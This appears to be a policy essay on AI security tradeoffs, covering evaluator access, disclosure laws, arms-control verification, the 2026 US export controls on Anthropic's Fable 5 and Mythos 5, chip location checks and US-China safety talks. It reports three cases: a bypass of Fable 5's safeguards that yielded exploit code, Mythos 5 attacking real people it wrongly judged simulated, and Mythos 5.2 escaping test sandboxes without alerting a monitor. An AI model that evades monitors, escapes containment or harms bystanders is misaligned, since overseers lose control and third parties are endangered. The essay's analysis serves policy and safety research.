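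Researchers could test this tradeoff directly by giving separate teams different levels of access to the same advanced models, each with known hidden faults, and counting both the faults found and the false alarms. Security specialists would try to steal the weights through the testers' accounts and equipment. No published study seems to have measured both fault detection and the risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues recommend collecting data from real evaluations, which would help if developers also reported security incidents. Until such evidence exists, supervised retraining seems worth offering for the most capable models, because it has shown a benefit and does not require giving anyone a copy of the weights.

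### Redaction in disclosure laws

Publishing safety documents creates a milder conflict, similar to the one INSAG-24 described over nuclear safety analyses that might help a saboteur. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

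The public still has to trust the developer's judgement about what to remove, but an investigator could later compare the redacted version with the original. SB 53 does not require developers to give outside testers access to their models.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's AI Office receives fuller documents than the public does. Signatories publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out material that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. This arrangement lets the office examine secrets without making them public, provided that it can keep them safe and has the expertise to assess them.

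The code also calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but it does not specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. Unless regulators adopt a definition like this, a developer can offer black-box access and call it appropriate.

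### Inspection by a rival state

An agreement between rival states to limit AI would need stronger checks, and the inspectors might work for an adversary. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring strong enough to verify a deal often reveals too much for a state to accept. In their model, one state may arm secretly while another monitors it. The first has no reason to cheat if

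δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm before it succeeds, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period. S is the joint benefit of the deal compared with its collapse. W is what the cheating state can expect once armed, V is what it gets if caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected net gain.

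Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is a minimum level at which a deal can hold. But monitoring also reveals military secrets, and above some maximum level the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping its word. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

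Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors partly because the sites they needed to see also held information about Saddam Hussein's personal security. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not air or land forces. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union at first failed to agree on inspections of medium-range missiles. They agreed after the United States proposed inspecting one production site, with a sensor that could recognise banned missiles without revealing details of others.

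The conditions that make this trade-off severe are common in AI. Military and civilian systems use similar chips and software, and a single data centre may hold weights, customer data and security systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the argument to AI and concludes that general arms control is unlikely to succeed. It argues that limits on superintelligence are more promising because a race to build it would be self-defeating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, states that believed this would be less tempted to cheat and could accept weaker monitoring.

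AI also has no obvious equivalent of the missile sensor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no measurement comparable to those in the nuclear field that could detect harmful AI behaviour before it occurs. Checking how much computing was used would be easier than judging a model's behaviour, and could be done without reading the model's weights. Cryptographic proofs might verify more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier versions of these proofs did not keep a model's design private. A rival that helped build the verification tools might also hide a flaw in them that let it cheat.

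Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. The weakness, as with an independent tester, is that the state must trust that its rival has not infiltrated the inspectors. The United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

Monitoring that is sufficient at first may not remain so. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. As that power grows, a secret restart would reach the frontier sooner, so deterring it takes more monitoring. In the paper's illustrative example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm to security from what inspectors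 learn. Given that harm, a pause could begin with inspections that both sides accept and later need ones that neither would allow.

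## Export controls against international safety work

Export controls are meant to keep advanced AI away from rivals and criminals, but they can also stop international work to test AI for faults or use it to repair software. Until 2026, US controls on AI mainly restricted chips and chipmaking equipment. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied controls to two models already in use, and foreign partners lost access the same day.

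### What controls can gain and lose

The main argument for export controls, as for keeping weights closed, is that they delay rivals. A rival that can't buy enough chips will train and run fewer advanced models, which gives defenders time to fix software before foreign hackers have the best models. Licensing also lets officials check who wants the technology and why.

Critics reply that controls based on nationality also restrict allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does not prepare the United States for a global AI crisis. Excluding them also weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need to respond together. Rivals may come to see American safety proposals as another attempt to hold them back.

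Much of this disagreement is about how precisely export controls can be targeted. If officials could keep a model from hostile intelligence services while letting British testers continue to use it, the objection about allies would largely disappear.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

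Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order included "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for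 everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The official who spoke to Axios added that the model should stay locked down until US national security agencies had strengthened their defences, perhaps within weeks.

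Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that Lutnick had given no details of the concern, and that the bypass it had reviewed exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It warned that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

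Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These are a developer's tests of its own product, but if they are right, the order did not keep that particular ability from a foreign military. A bypass that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 would have been a much better reason for urgency, but Anthropic wrote that no tester had found one.

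The order also stretched export law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two novel steps: Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners of all nationalities. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

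### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

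On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these terms, which come from a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

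Accounts differ on what happened next. SC Magazine UK reported that Fable 5 came back with a system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no such system and offers the model to users globally. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the limited return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Anthropic and the letter quoted by Axios both give 26 June. Anthropic and the letter are the better sources on both points.

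Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access as soon as the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over access for its other domestic and international partners. The government therefore seems to have kept informally approving access for some users after the legal restriction ended.

### What foreign testers and defenders lost

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes three groups that need access to advanced models: governments, independent evaluators, and defenders who look for flaws in their own systems. The June order affected all three groups.

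UK AISI had tested both models before their release. The order contained no known exemption for safety institutes, and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays a report in The Telegraph that Washington gave Britain "zero chance" of one. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the models were unavailable worldwide. The minister did not say whether the institute had kept any access. It probably lost access to the models for two and a half to six weeks, because the controls ended on 30 June and its testers were using Mythos 5 again by 25 July.

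The institute had already finished its pre-release work, so it likely missed follow-up testing, such as checking the new safeguards that Anthropic built in response to Amazon's findings. Anthropic names only CAISI as having tested those safeguards.

The July tests suggest what a longer exclusion could have left undiscovered. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute ran seven models through 122 attempts at simulated attacks and found 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said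 an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so the finding was useful beyond Anthropic.

The order deprived cyber defenders of a tool they were using. The European Union secured an offer of Mythos access in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it hampered efforts to find and patch software flaws. American defenders also lost the models for at least two weeks, during a period that officials wanted to use to strengthen American defences.

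*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. It also reports a warning from the AI critic Gary Marcus that the restriction could persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories. A control on foreign staff can therefore reduce the lead it is meant to protect, and some of the staff it excludes may work on safety.

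Commerce could have written a more precise order that exempted allied safety institutes by name from the start, as the exemption of 26 June did for certain organisations and their foreign employees. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would help most if it specified which testers would keep access in an emergency.

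### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations did receive it. British officials feared that US companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, and no published evidence confirms that the administration requested this.

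No known export control applied to the model at that point. Anthropic might still have been cautious because Lutnick could reimpose the June controls, or it might have had a commercial or practical reason. OpenAI's cooperation with the institute is evidence against a general American policy of excluding it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. The EU's cybersecurity agency also began testing Mythos 5 in September, though it did not get Mythos 5.1.

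UK AISI did test the next model, Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on its testing of models before deployment. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Testers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the 45% excludes refusals.

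The September exclusion therefore looks more like an exception than a lasting policy. It also shows how much the institute depends on companies' goodwill, because Anthropic could withhold a model from it without giving a reason.

### Location checks on chips

Controls on chips have their own conflict with security, although they don't take a finished model away from anyone. Smugglers can buy chips in a permitted country and move them to a prohibited one. Checking the chips' location would help officials notice this.

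In one design, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays make most replies slower than this limit, so a slow reply does not prove that someone has moved the chip, though repeated slow replies could justify an inspection. The check also fails if a smuggler can extract the key and answer from somewhere else.

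A chip's buyer may see a built-in tracking feature as a weakness. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, over alleged risks of "backdoors" (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

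A timed signature does not require the power to read a customer's data or switch off a chip, but a customer cannot easily confirm that the chip's built-in software does nothing else. Publishing the code and letting both countries' experts examine it would help, although they could still miss a hidden fault in the hardware. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so security may not have been its only motive for questioning Nvidia.

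### Computing power and the autumn talks

China has a large shortage of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

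This is good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence about its cause. It compares two sites rather than two countries, and Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without any controls. China has also discouraged purchases of some chips that Washington would allow. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that licensed chips were still not moving to China in September 2026. Controls probably account for a good part of the gap, since they restrict both Nvidia's sales and the equipment that Chinese manufacturers need. Their effect on capability is smaller than the 7% figure suggests, because the leading Chinese open models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks.

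The controls did not stop the American and Chinese governments from talking about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it in May 2026 without signing anything, and in September their officials held a dialogue on AI alongside trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but their officials had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when extensive chip controls were already in place.

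After the leaders met later that month, China said the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI, according to Stan, in *'Always under human control'* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two sides also agreed to set up a communication channel and hold another round of talks in November.

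At their Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US had tightened its chip controls just beforehand, though this is based on a single report. These meetings show that controls and talks can coexist. They are weaker evidence on technical cooperation, because neither a communication channel nor a promise of guardrails requires either country to show the other how its models work.

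### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

Nuclear history offers some guidance on how far technical cooperation can go. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why states sometimes help rivals make their nuclear weapons safer and sometimes refuse. He argues that the decision depends partly on how complex the safety technology is. A country can share a simple measure as a general idea, but a complex one may depend on tacit knowledge, which specialists acquire through practice and pass on by working together. That close contact can expose secrets about the weapons.

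Permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, illustrate the difference between sharing the idea for a safety measure and sharing its design. In 1962 a US defence official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider similar locks. The United States could do this without revealing how its own locks worked.

Helping Pakistan after 2001 was harder. In *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (The New York Times), Sanger and Broad (2007) reported that the United States provided equipment and training for nuclear security but decided against sharing the locks themselves. Pakistani officials worried that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". China's questions about the H20 reflect much the same fear of trusting a security device designed by a rival.

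*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to AI by asking whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. For example, a protocol for reporting accidents can specify what to report and how quickly without describing how anyone trains a model.

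Some other safety work is harder to separate from capability. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A detailed test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could show a hostile state which information matters. Rivals could share such a test's general method and overall results while keeping the questions secret.

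The British findings on Mythos 5 are easy to share by this standard. A Chinese laboratory could learn from them that an agent may attack real people while reasoning that they are simulated, and could check its own agents for this fault without using Mythos 5. But discovering the fault required access to the model, so access controls can reduce safety knowledge even when nobody restricts its publication.

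### Telling the effect of controls from rivalry

The June order is the clearest evidence that an export control can reduce cooperation by itself. Britain and the EU are not military rivals of the United States, yet the order ended Europe's access within days of its being offered. General rivalry with China may explain why officials wrote the order, but that rivalry alone would not have cut off the Europeans that week.

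The effect of export controls on safety cooperation with China is much harder to isolate, because the US government tends to tighten controls when relations are already poor. Researchers could compare joint projects that need controlled chips or models with similar projects that do not. If only the first group declined after a new control and recovered when officials relaxed it, the control would be the likely cause. A decline in both groups would point to rivalry or a general fear of working with the other country.

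Governments sometimes state the cause themselves. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. If China similarly suspended the AI dialogue and blamed chip controls, that would be direct evidence of the cause, although a government can also cite a convenient grievance for a decision made on other grounds. For Mythos 5.1, the most useful evidence would be any correspondence between Anthropic and the Commerce Department from before the release.
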